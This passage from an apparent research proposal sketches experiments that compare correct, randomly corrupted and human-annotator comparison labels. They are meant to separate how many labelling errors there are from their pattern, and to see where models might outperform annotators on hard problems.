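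The runs with correct labels would show how much the model could learn at each level. The runs with randomly corrupted labels would separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Suppose that, on the hardest problems, correct labels raise accuracy by 20 points, randomly corrupted labels by 12 and the annotators' labels by 3. Eight points of the loss would then come from the number of errors and nine from their non-random pattern.

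The annotator accuracy at which comparisons stop helping would also matter. If it were close to chance, collecting more comparisons might be enough for most tasks. But if comparisons stopped helping while annotators still chose the better answer 65% of the time, shared mistakes would be the more likely cause, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

The researchers would need to record how hard each problem is for the pretrained model as well as for people. Problems that are hard for people but easy for the model offer the best chance of outperforming the annotators. On problems that are hard for both, the model produces few correct answers to reward. An average over the two groups could hide a failure on the problems that are hard for both.
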